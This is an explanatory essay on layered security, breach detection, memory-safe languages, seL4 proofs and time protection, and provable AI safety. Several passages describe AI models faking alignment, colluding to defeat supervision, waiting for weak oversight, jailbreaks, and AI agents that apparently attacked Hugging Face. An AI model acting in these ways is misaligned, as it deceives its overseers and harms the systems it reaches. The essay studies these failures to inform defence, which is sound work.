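Both companies had software defenses against Foreshadow. They cleared the cache before running a customer's virtual machine, and kept customers who didn't trust each other from sharing a core. These defenses slowed the machines much less than a complete fix would have, but they left brief periods in which the *hypervisor*, the program that runs all the virtual machines, could share a core with a customer. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit these periods in practice.

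The researchers did exploit it by combining Foreshadow with a piece of hypervisor code that was harmless by itself. They rented machines as ordinary customers would, but they had the companies' permission and attacked only their own virtual machines.

At Google, the attack recovered the secret key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts, which took 14.2 hours on average. It succeeded in all ten attempts with heavy background activity on the same hardware. At Amazon, the attack also read data from the hypervisor, but none of it was sensitive or came from other virtual machines. Amazon had removed customers' memory from the hypervisor's address map, so the attack could not make the hypervisor fetch it.

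Hertogh and colleagues call the lower-overhead measures *spot mitigations*, because they block particular ways of using a flaw. Google had tried another one in 2020, when it searched its hypervisor for pieces of code like the one in the attack and removed those it found, but it missed at least one. Amazon's extra measure was a *blanket mitigation*, which worked whichever piece of code an attacker tried to misuse, for the same reason that KAISER stopped Meltdown.

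This is unusually direct evidence that an extra layer can help, because the researchers used essentially the same attack on both clouds and Amazon confirmed why its customers' data stayed out of reach. In Amazon's own account, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi also says that customers' data on the company's Nitro system was not at risk. The researchers were more careful, since they had not checked whether a customer's data might leak from other places, such as the buffers that hold incoming and outgoing data. CyberScoop adds that Amazon had sponsored part of the work. One attack on one type of machine at each company does not show that Amazon's cloud is safer in general.

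Many companies count detection as another layer, but it did not help here. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of experiments, even though Google had a system that checked for certain attacks of this kind.

Google paid the researchers over $150,000 and then deployed *address space isolation*, which its engineers had already worked on and which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's address space most of the time. *Address Space Isolation*, by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, had described the existing defenses as either high in overhead or incomplete.

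### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI companies have borrowed defense in depth from safety engineering. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind uses it in its plans for preventing misuse. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the layers would fail independently. They examine seven techniques for *alignment* (getting an AI system to behave as people intend) and seven conditions under which they might fail.

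Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI:

- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer.
- In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, another AI does the rating according to rules that people wrote.
- In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

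According to Dung and Mai, all three techniques could fail if a model learned early on to pretend to be aligned. Growing AI abilities also threaten all three. Human feedback fails once people can no longer judge the model's answers, and the other two could fail if abilities jump too far between generations of AI for the supervisor to keep up. All three also work only if judging an answer is easier than producing one and good behavior in training carries over to new situations. The main difference is that human feedback doesn't depend on one AI supervising another, so two AIs can't collude to defeat it. Because the techniques share so many weaknesses, a company that used all three might have little more protection than a single layer would give.

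Dung and Mai find two other techniques more complementary. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, unless the debaters collude. *Representation engineering* finds patterns inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Collusion isn't a problem because it doesn't rely on a second AI, but it might fail on a model that had learned to deceive early enough. Together the two would cover most of the conditions on the list. Both would still be vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, as are all but one of the seven techniques.

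The exception is *Scientist AI*, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be tempted to build something else.

All of this is reasoned judgment, not measurement, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Their text and summary table are inconsistent in places, for example on whether deception threatens *iterated amplification*, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition may not always do so, and nobody has the numbers to put into Eckhardt and Lee's formula. Even with those numbers, the formula might be too optimistic here, because a model hiding its aims would be more like an attacker than a random fault and could wait for a situation in which all the techniques were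 weak.

### When one more layer is worth adding

Suppose the company with five file scanners can add one more defense. A sixth scanner that misses only 10% of attacks would hardly change the total share of attacks missed. Instead, the company could open each file on a separate computer with nothing worth stealing on it, and pass on only a plain picture of the contents. Suppose this misses half of all attacks, but works equally well against known and unknown classes because it doesn't have to recognize anything. It would cut the total from 2% to 1%, about 3,000 times the improvement from the sixth scanner. Dung and Mai similarly argue that an alignment technique that fails more often can still be the better research investment if it fails under different conditions.

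An attacker who uses only the unknown class now gets through half the time instead of always. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that the new layer stops ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. So the company also has to limit his attempts or notice them.

To find out whether a layer differs from the others, a designer can list what must be true for each defense to work and look for assumptions that appear on every list. All five scanners assume that the attack resembles an earlier one, while the separate computer assumes only that its isolation holds. The designer can make these lists without imagining the attack. A new layer protects against an unknown class of attack if its assumptions can stay true when the attack makes the other layers' assumptions false.

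The lists will leave out assumptions that people don't know they are making. Before 2018, few designers would have listed the assumption that a processor's discarded work leaves no trace, although almost every defense on the machine depended on it. One precaution is to choose layers that have as little in common as possible, even physically. An offline copy of the company's records doesn't depend on that assumption, and neither does an employee who phones to confirm a large payment, though a good liar might fool her.

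If the layers really are different, an attacker needs a separate way past each one. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal who might spend a year looking for one flaw, but a much smaller obstacle for anyone who finds flaws quickly.

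## Assume breach: noticing, containing and recovering from an unknown attack

An attacker who finds flaws quickly may eventually get past every layer. Defenders can prepare by designing and running a system as if an attacker were already inside, an approach engineers call *assume breach*. They still try to keep attackers out, but they also try to limit what an intruder can do.

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the American standards agency, assumes that a skilled and well-funded attacker will get in and stay for a long time. Modern systems are so large and complex that he will always find some weakness in the software, the staff or the suppliers. The defenders can't be certain they have removed him, and even if they have, he may come back. Sometimes they can only slow him down until the organization has finished its most important work, and they may have to sacrifice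 less important parts of the system. A hospital, for instance, might give up its billing computers to keep its intensive care unit running.

### Checks at every door

Companies used to concentrate on guarding the edge of their network, and anyone who logged in could reach a wide range of machines inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, compare this to an airport, where everyone who passes a single security checkpoint is trusted and can mingle in the boarding area.

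*Zero trust* moves access checks as close as possible to each resource it protects. Suppose an accountant wants to open the payroll file. A program called the policy engine checks who she is, whether her job requires the file, whether her laptop has the latest updates, and perhaps whether she normally works at this hour. If it approves, a gateway in front of the file lets her in for that session. The customer database requires a separate check. Working from head office earns her no extra trust, because the company treats its own network as no safer than a café's.

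John Kindervag coined the name "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester, but the idea is older. In 2004, a group called the Jericho Forum was already publicizing the weakness of a single fixed defense around a large network.

If an intruder uses an unknown flaw to take over the accountant's laptop, he can open whatever she could open. To get any further, he has to make more requests, which the company can refuse and record. But the company now depends heavily on the policy engine, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the engine's decisions among the threats to such a system. The company also can't impose these rules on the anonymous public, so its website still has to accept requests from strangers.

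### From the first record to the repair

Once an intruder is inside, defenders have six jobs, which overlap in practice:

1. **Record.** Computers log events such as logins and network connections, and send copies to a separate machine where the intruder can't easily erase them.
2. **Detect.** Programs and people search the logs for signs of an intruder.
3. **Contain.** Defenders disconnect captured machines and suspend captured accounts.
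4. **Evict.** They remove everything he could use to get back in, such as hidden accounts and altered programs, and change any passwords he may have stolen. They try to do this all at once, because he may use whatever they leave.
5. **Restore.** They rebuild damaged systems from copies they trust.
6. **Repair.** They fix the flaw that let him in.

Defenders need to understand a flaw only to repair it. They can disconnect a compromised machine without knowing how the attacker got in, but until they find out, the attacker may return the same way.

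Some measures work even when defenders don't know there is an intruder. NIST lists several, including *non-persistence*, which means keeping things only for a limited time. A company could erase a web server every night and rebuild it from a clean copy. An intruder who needs three days to find what he wants would have to break in again each day, or move to a machine the company doesn't erase.

### Seeing the effects without knowing the cause

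Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes two main ways a program can look for intruders. *Signature detection* looks for behavior that people have already identified as bad, and *anomaly detection* flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. The company with five file scanners used signatures, which is why all five missed the class that nobody had described. In an American military evaluation that Axelsson discusses, signature detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them.

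Anomaly detection can work against an unknown method because breaking in is usually only the first step. An intruder who has captured one laptop still has to look around, gain more access rights, reach other machines and send data out. A defender who doesn't know how the intruder got in can still notice if an accountant's laptop starts contacting 200 machines it never contacted before, or sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning.

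But an intruder can move slowly and, as Axelsson points out, gradually train the detector to classify his behavior as normal. He can also copy the habits of the person whose account he stole.

Some attacks have hardly any visible effects. A program that uses Spectre to read a password doesn't need to contact other machines or gain extra privileges first. Defenders may notice the thief later if he logs in with the password from an unusual place or at an unusual hour. But if he stole something that is valuable just to know, such as a weapon design, he may never need to come back.

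### Ten real alerts among a thousand false ones

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. The company buys a detector that flags 99% of the intruder's events and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it produces about

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alerts and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about one alert in 100 is real, even though the detector is right more than 99% of the time. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day.

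People commit the *base-rate fallacy* when they overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is. A detector that caught all ten of the intruder's events would hardly help, since it would add one true alert every ten days. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to reduce false alarms to 1 in 100,000 innocent events.

Axelsson reached the same requirement for a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. With perfect detection, two-thirds of the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at 1 in 1,000. He assumed that a security officer could tolerate half the alarms being false, but studies of power stations and other plants suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the system by that point.

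The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson found test results had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. These were systems from the 1990s, and he noted that nobody had proved better ones impossible. Still, the kind of detector most likely to notice unknown attacks also raised the most false alarms.

The company can do better by looking at each account's events together. Suppose its million events come from 10,000 accounts with 100 events each, and the intruder uses only one account. If false alerts occur independently, an innocent account has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of three or more of them in a day. Investigators who look only at accounts with at least three alerts would find one or two innocent accounts and, almost certainly, the intruder's.

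Real false alerts can come in clusters. An employee who moves to a new department may set off dozens in a morning. The intruder can also spread his ten events over ten accounts or ten days.

A decoy avoids much of the problem. The company can create an administrator's account that no employee uses and leave its password where an intruder might find it. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to log in to the account, so the company has time to investigate every attempt. The decoy doesn't help if the intruder recognizes it or has no need for another account.

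### FireEye and the second phone

In late November 2020, FireEye, an American security company, received an automated alert that an employee had registered a second phone to receive login codes. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the alert had a severity rating of zero. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that people often register phones when a popular new model comes out (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). But someone at FireEye checked with the employee, who had not registered the second phone.

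More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost around the clock for several weeks. The Record recounts how they traced the intrusion to a server running Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. They had run out of other leads, so they took the program apart, read its machine code and found malicious code hidden in official updates. The attackers had tampered with the updates at SolarWinds, and its customers had installed them as usual.

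FireEye announced its own break-in on 8 December, warned SolarWinds on 12 December and published signs of the attack the next day so that others could search for it. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also triggered a built-in feature that made the malicious code stop running. This made the code much harder for the intruders to use, but it didn't remove them from networks they had already entered.

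The intruders had also accessed tools that FireEye used to test its customers' security. FireEye couldn't take the tools back, so it released more than 500 countermeasures to make them less useful to attackers. By February 2021, Mandia had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools in an attack.

FireEye's success came late and depended on luck. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports that the intruders had been there for several months. They would work for three hours one day and then stay away for a week, so a rule that counted alerts per account per day might well have missed them. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* reports that the victims included nine US government agencies and roughly 100 others.

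The US Justice Department had already seen the attack without recognizing it. In late May 2020, it noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system, according to Wired reporting quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). ReversingLabs, a security company that quotes the same reporting, adds that investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability. The department bought Orion in August.

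The department had better evidence than FireEye, since its alert directly identified the server. But its investigation apparently stopped when nobody could find the cause. FireEye couldn't dismiss what it had found, because a person had said that the phone wasn't his. This suggests that defenders should contain an unexplained effect first and explain it later, although the thousand false alerts a day make that hard to do.

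The attack had reached thousands of organizations through a supplier they shared, so once FireEye had found the code, every other customer could look for it. Most victims didn't know they had been compromised until the police or a business partner told them. Mandia asked Congress to make such warnings faster by letting companies report break-ins confidentially, as pilots and air traffic controllers report safety incidents. His company sells help with break-ins, but its experience with this attack supports his argument.

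### A race against irreversible damage

Defenders stop an attack in time if they detect and contain it before it does damage they cannot undo. Suppose an attacker needs five steps to destroy a company's records, and each takes an hour. The defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each step as it ends, and then need an hour and a half to cut the attacker off. They succeed if they notice any of the first three steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%.

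Now suppose the attacker automates his work and takes a minute over each step, without becoming any stealthier or inventing anything. The defenders are just as likely to notice him, but he finishes in five minutes and they still need 90 to respond, so they always lose.

If the defenders also automate, with a program that cuts the intruder off ten seconds after the first alert, their chance rises to 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. But at the company with a million events a day, a program that acted on every alert would cut off innocent people about a thousand times a day. A milder response, such as asking the user to confirm a login by phone, would annoy innocent users less, but it would not have stopped FireEye's intruder, who had registered his own phone.

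Defenders can also slow the attacker down. The company could make its backup system wait three days before carrying out any order to delete a copy, and notify several people in the meantime. Honest administrators seldom need to delete backups in a hurry. An attacker who can do everything else in five minutes would still have to wait three days, unless he finds a way around the rule.

The best-known figures for this race come from Mandiant, an investigation company that Mandia founded and Google now owns. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who hide in network-edge equipment, which often lacks standard monitoring.

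The median time to detect an intrusion was 146 days in 2015, according to a press report reposted by Fixed Intel. Detection has probably improved since then, but by less than the fall in the median suggests. The median leaves out intruders nobody has found, and it also falls when more attackers are extortionists, who have to tell their victims about the attack to get paid. A better sign of improvement is that organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024.

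Attackers have sped up too. Often one criminal group breaks in and hands the access to another, which does the damage. Kutscher puts the median time before this hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, since the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The damage itself can take longer. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity. The second group eventually destroyed the backups and locked the victim's machines for ransom.

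Seventy minutes is enough time to disconnect one computer if someone treats the first alert as urgent. Kutscher recommends doing so even for routine malware, but a company can follow this advice only if it has few enough false alarms.

Finding out who is behind an attack can take longer than noticing it. AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its later technical report.

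Patches often come too late to prevent the first attacks. Kutscher estimates that attackers now first exploit a flaw, on average, about seven days before its patch is released. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could skew this mean heavily, so it doesn't show that most attacks begin before the patch. But when attacks do begin days before the patch, even a company that installs every patch within the hour has been exposed for that time.

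### A copy the attacker did not reach

Victims whose files are locked for ransom have less reason to pay if they have another copy. Kutscher describes how criminals increasingly go after the backups too, for instance by creating administrator accounts and deleting copies from cloud storage, which leaves the victim to pay or rebuild. They also attack the software that runs a company's virtual machines, which can disable all of them at once.

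He recommends storing backups in a form that nobody can alter and keeping them separate from the company's main login system. An attacker who has captured every administrator's account, by whatever method, still can't use those accounts to destroy the copies. This is another use of compartmentalization, and it fails if an unknown path connects the backups to the rest of the network.

The company also has to know which backup is clean. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that runs on network equipment and often survives restarts and ordinary clean-ups, have stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. If a company keeps its backups for only 90 days too, then after a 400-day intrusion it has no backup from before the break-in and no longer has the logs that would show how the intruder got in.

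It can reduce this risk by restoring only its data, such as customer lists and accounts, and installing fresh programs from their makers. But in the SolarWinds attack, the infection came from the maker's official update. NIST mentions deeper hiding places, including the tools programmers use to build software, the code that starts a machine before its operating system loads, and the design of a chip. If an attacker has altered a chip's design, buying a new chip of the same model won't help. The company would need equipment from another source, and some assurance that the attacker hadn't reached that too.

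An intruder can also alter data without deleting it. If he changes a few bank account numbers each week, a recent backup will contain the altered numbers. To find them, the company needs records that he couldn't change, perhaps the customers' own statements.

Defenders can notice, contain and recover from an attack whose method they don't understand, provided that it has effects they can see, leaves them time to act and leaves their backups intact. If the first visible effect is the damage, they can only restore from backups. Backups can restore a hospital's altered records, but they can't bring back a patient who died because of the changes.

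## Removing whole classes of flaw, and what a proof leaves out

Engineers can sometimes avoid the race to contain damage by making a failure impossible. In *Secure Systems Development*, a textbook chapter, Ross Anderson gives the example of a switch that reverses an electric motor. The switch has two contacts that should move together. In the obvious circuit, if only one moves, the battery short-circuits and may start a fire. If the engineer swaps the battery and the motor, the switch still reverses the motor, but the same failure short-circuits only the motor. The engineer doesn't have to know what would make a contact stick, whether rust, dirt or sabotage.

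Software makers usually wait until somebody finds a vulnerability, patch it, and wait for the next one. To get ahead of attackers, they have to remove the cause shared by a whole class of vulnerabilities.

### Memory errors and the languages that prevent them

Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 16 letters, and the next position in memory records whether the user is an administrator. If the programmer forgot to check the name's length and a visitor types 17 letters, the 17th overwrites that record. Attackers have used memory errors like this to take over whole machines. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) states that such errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year.

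Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, where programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. Researchers have spent decades developing mitigations, but attackers have kept finding ways around them. According to Williams-King and colleagues, the only lasting solutions are to prove that the code has no such errors or to write it in a *memory-safe language* such as Rust, Go or Python.

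A memory-safe language lets a program access a piece of memory only within its bounds, and only while that memory is still in use for the same purpose. If the program tries to store a seventeenth letter in space reserved for sixteen, it stops with an error. Rust's compiler, which translates the program into machine code, also rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. These checks defeat any exploit that needs a memory error to work, including those nobody has invented yet.

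Google has been writing much of Android's new code in Rust while leaving a lot of old C and C++ in place. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The share was above 70% from 2019 to 2021 and has been below 70% every year since.

Memory errors' share of all flaws can also fall because other flaws become more common. Suppose instead that there were 30 other flaws for every 70 memory errors at the start, and that the number of other flaws stayed constant. For the share to reach 20%, the memory errors would have to fall from 70 to 7.5. The total would then be 62.5% lower, but all 30 other flaws would remain.

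Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++. One flaw is a small sample, and people have had less time to look for flaws in the newer code. But even if five more remain undiscovered, the rate would be 1.2 per million, still more than 800 times lower than in the older code.

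The one flaw was in a program that decodes images, in a block of code marked "unsafe". Programmers use unsafe blocks for things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Google caught the flaw before any public release. Attackers couldn't have exploited it anyway on phones with Android's default memory allocator, which puts forbidden areas of memory beside large pieces of data. Writing past the end of the data would have crashed the program.

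Most defenses against Rowhammer and Spectre made computers slower, but Rust seems to have saved Google time. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers have to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but teams may have chosen Rust for the projects that suited it best.

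Nobody can quickly rewrite all the world's C and C++. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, enforces much the same rule in hardware, so programmers can recompile most of their old code without changing it. A pointer is normally a number that gives the address of some data. CHERI replaces it with a *capability*, which also records where the permitted memory starts and ends and what the program may do there. The processor checks these limits at every access. A program can narrow a capability's limits but not widen them, and a hidden tag lets the processor recognize a forgery.

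Memory safety alone wouldn't have stopped Spectre or Rowhammer. The victim's code in the Spectre example already contained the bounds check that a memory-safe language would have added, and a Rowhammer attacker accesses only memory he is allowed to use.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

A more ambitious method is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The best-known program verified this way is seL4, a *microkernel*, or operating system core that does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs.

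The engineers with the eight-command controller could test all 2,048 possible messages, but a kernel has to handle an unlimited number of request sequences. A proof can cover them all. Engineers first prove that a rule holds when the kernel starts, then prove for each operation that if the rule holds before it, the rule also holds afterwards. The rule then holds after any sequence of operations, including sequences that attackers have not yet invented.

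The seL4 project proved in 2009 that the kernel's C code follows its specification. It later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and that the specification implies certain security properties, including confidentiality. Confidentiality here means that if program B has no right to a secret belonging to program A, changing only that secret doesn't change anything B can observe.

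All of this depends on assumptions, which the project publishes in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Several of them match attacks from earlier sections:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM chips) and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | An ordinary programming mistake |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Rowhammer |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | A hijacked graphics card with the IOMMU off |
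| The model includes every route by which information can travel (needed only for confidentiality) | Spectre |

The project says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The team had already warned in 2013, in *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement*, that the proof did not cover the fine-grained timing of the hardware, and they doubted that anyone could fully prevent timing leaks on ordinary processors. So seL4's developers were better prepared than the builder of the fortress with twelve keys, who didn't know that his proof left out time, but their knowing about the gap did not close it.

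### How a secret gets past a correct proof

Suppose program A holds a secret number from 0 to 63, and program B is a spy. They take turns on one processor and share no memory. The cache, in a simplified version, has 64 slots numbered from 0. B could use Spectre as follows:

1. B trains the branch predictor to guess wrongly in A's code, then fills every cache slot with its own data.
2. The kernel switches to A. Because of the wrong guess, A speculatively reads its own secret, which is 19, and uses it to choose another address in its own memory. A has permission for both reads.
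3. The second read brings data into slot 19 and pushes B's data out. The processor then discovers its mistake and discards the results.
4. The kernel switches back to B, which reads its own 64 pieces of data and times each one. Number 19 is slow.

The kernel kept B out of A's memory throughout, as the proof guarantees. In the model, B finds the same data in its memory whether A's secret is 19 or 42, so the two imaginary runs look identical. On the real chip, one read takes longer in one run than in the other, but the model has no cache and no clock precise enough to measure the difference.

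### Putting time into the model

Ge, Yarom and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Time Protection* (2018). Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory. With time protection, they would also stop one program's activity from affecting how fast another runs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the kernel can do this either by dividing a part of the processor between programs or by returning that part to a fixed state before the next program runs.

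The larger caches are big enough to divide, but the smallest caches and the branch predictor are not, so the kernel clears those at every switch. Clearing a cache takes longer if A has changed a lot of data, so the delay would leak information about A to B. If clearing takes between 5 and 20 microseconds, the kernel makes B wait the full 20 every time.

Heiser (2018), who worked on the proposal, says this removes the covert channels Spectre and Meltdown need. It wouldn't protect two websites in one browser process from each other, because the kernel doesn't detect when the processor moves from one site's code to the other's.

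The kernel also needs help from the processor. In tests, x86 and ARM chips had no instruction to clear many of the parts that leak, and some of those parts could not be turned off either. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an open RISC-V processor that has the missing features, including an instruction that clears the whole core and then waits until a set time.

The proof is still unfinished. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, told a conference in September that the original plan had caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, not counting those already repaired. Under that plan, the model would record every address the kernel touches. Many of the old proofs relied on an operation changing nothing, but it now changed the record. The team is instead trying to prove that the kernel never refers to anything outside a fixed set of addresses.

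Another problem arises when the kernel is supposed to let data flow in only one direction. When the receiver reads a message from shared memory, it can push the sender's data out of the cache. The sender can detect that its data now takes longer to access, so the receiver can signal back to the sender just by reading. The team's tests show that the kernel can prevent this by copying the message into separate memory during the switch.

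There is also a gap at the software end. Sison says the project has not proved quite what developers would expect from seL4's manual. For instance, a program can ask the kernel for a signal and then wait until another program sends one. He knows of no project that has fully proved what the waiting program can rely on when it wakes up, though his group has nearly finished some cases.

Even a complete proof of time protection would leave out power use, heat and radio waves. A proof rules out every attack within its model that would break the property, however intelligent the attacker, but it rules out nothing outside the model. Somebody has to check by other means that the model includes everything that matters.

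### Resting AI safety on proofs

A defense that works regardless of the attacker's intelligence appeals to people who worry about superhuman AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. It proposes that AI write *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof, and DNA synthesizers and drones would also need one to act.

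They don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because the networks' inner workings are too messy. Instead, AI would discover a method, and software would turn it into ordinary code. Tegmark describes a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, in which a network learned to add numbers, an automated tool translated what it had learned into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact specification, unlike most jobs people give to AI.

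*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

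Their definition also requires the world model to cover all the effects that matter for safety, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Caution can deal with some unknowns. For example, a designer who can't predict an attacker's messages can assume that the attacker may send any message. But that assumption doesn't cover the timing of the messages.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. So perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

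Biology is much harder. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that researchers recently discovered RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they don't really know what it does. A model of the body built a few years earlier would have left it out.

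Omohundro replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have good models of the things they build. Above all, he argued, nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because designers can choose systems that are easy to verify. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of one kind of self-verification are computationally intractable. Omohundro's last point partly answers this, since a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases.

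Another participant in the discussion thought Dickson had attacked a much broader claim than the proposals need. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it never makes certain pathogens, and this wouldn't require simulating a human body. That is a good answer for the pathogens the proof covers, but the proof gives no protection against a new one.

Omohundro said he was aiming for infrastructure that attackers "in a specified class" provably cannot break. A critic replied that proving a program secure is very different from proving it harmless to everyone else. To prove that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in a stranger's database server, a programmer would need a specification that covers a flaw nobody has found. An AI could also build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure, which Omohundro called a potentially huge problem.

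The proponents' argument is better for locks, chips and other things that people design, but a superhuman inventor could also attack bodies, minds and societies, where Dickson's is better.

AI could make proofs take much less work. Tegmark and Omohundro say that verifying seL4 took "gargantuan effort", and in 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. An AI that good might repair Sison's 685 breakages in an afternoon, and the proof checker would reject any mistakes. But somebody would still have had to notice that the model needed a clock. Dickson expects AI to help much less with models and specifications than with proofs.

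### Patching language models

Williams-King and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating the mistake software makers made with C. A company trains a language model on a huge amount of text, then *fine-tunes* it on examples of requests it should refuse. Users find *jailbreaks*, wordings that get around this training. When the company trains the model to resist those, users find others. One simple phrase worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months.

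The two problems also have a similar cause. In many memory attacks, the computer treats the attacker's data as instructions. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous piece of text, with no strict boundary between them. Jailbreaks are also much cheaper to find than to prevent. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep winning until developers design models to be safe from the beginning. They recommend separating instructions from data, and guarantees of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. (Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.)

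Williams-King and colleagues are probably right about why the patches keep failing, but it is less clear that their remedy would work as well as Rust did. The rule against memory errors takes one sentence to state, and a machine can check it. No such rule separates harmful answers from harmless ones, since the same explanation of a lock can help a locksmith or a burglar. They acknowledge that human intentions are hard to formalize. They suggest, among other things, an AI that stays uncertain about what people want and so asks before doing something risky.

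A strict boundary between instructions and data is easier to specify. It would stop a stranger's text from overriding the developer's instructions, but a model could still do harm while following those instructions.

### Describing the class in advance

People can remove a class of flaw only if they can describe it beforehand, but the description doesn't have to mention any particular attack. Time protection, for example, should also stop leaks through parts of the core that nobody has exploited yet, as long as the kernel clears them. But its designers could write that rule only because they already knew that timing carries information.

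Suppose Yudkowsky's eleventh-century man wants a proof that no enemy can cool his house. He can state that goal exactly, but to prove it he needs a model of everything that can cool a house. His model would include open doors, snow and river water but not air conditioners, so an enemy with one could cool the house even if the proof contained no mistakes.

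## Who finds new flaws first, and what AI has changed

Defenders can't remove a class of flaw until somebody discovers it, so it matters who discovers it first. Researchers published both Rowhammer and Spectre before any known criminal use, so manufacturers could start on repairs while attackers still had to turn a laboratory demonstration into something profitable. If a spy agency had found these flaws first, it might have kept them secret.

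### Telling the maker first

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the maker, wait for a fix and then publish, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. The wait is limited because makers would have little reason to hurry if they could keep a flaw secret forever. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the industry's convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch.

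Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old version of a program with the patched one, find what changed, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) says patched flaws are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch is "a roadmap to the bug".

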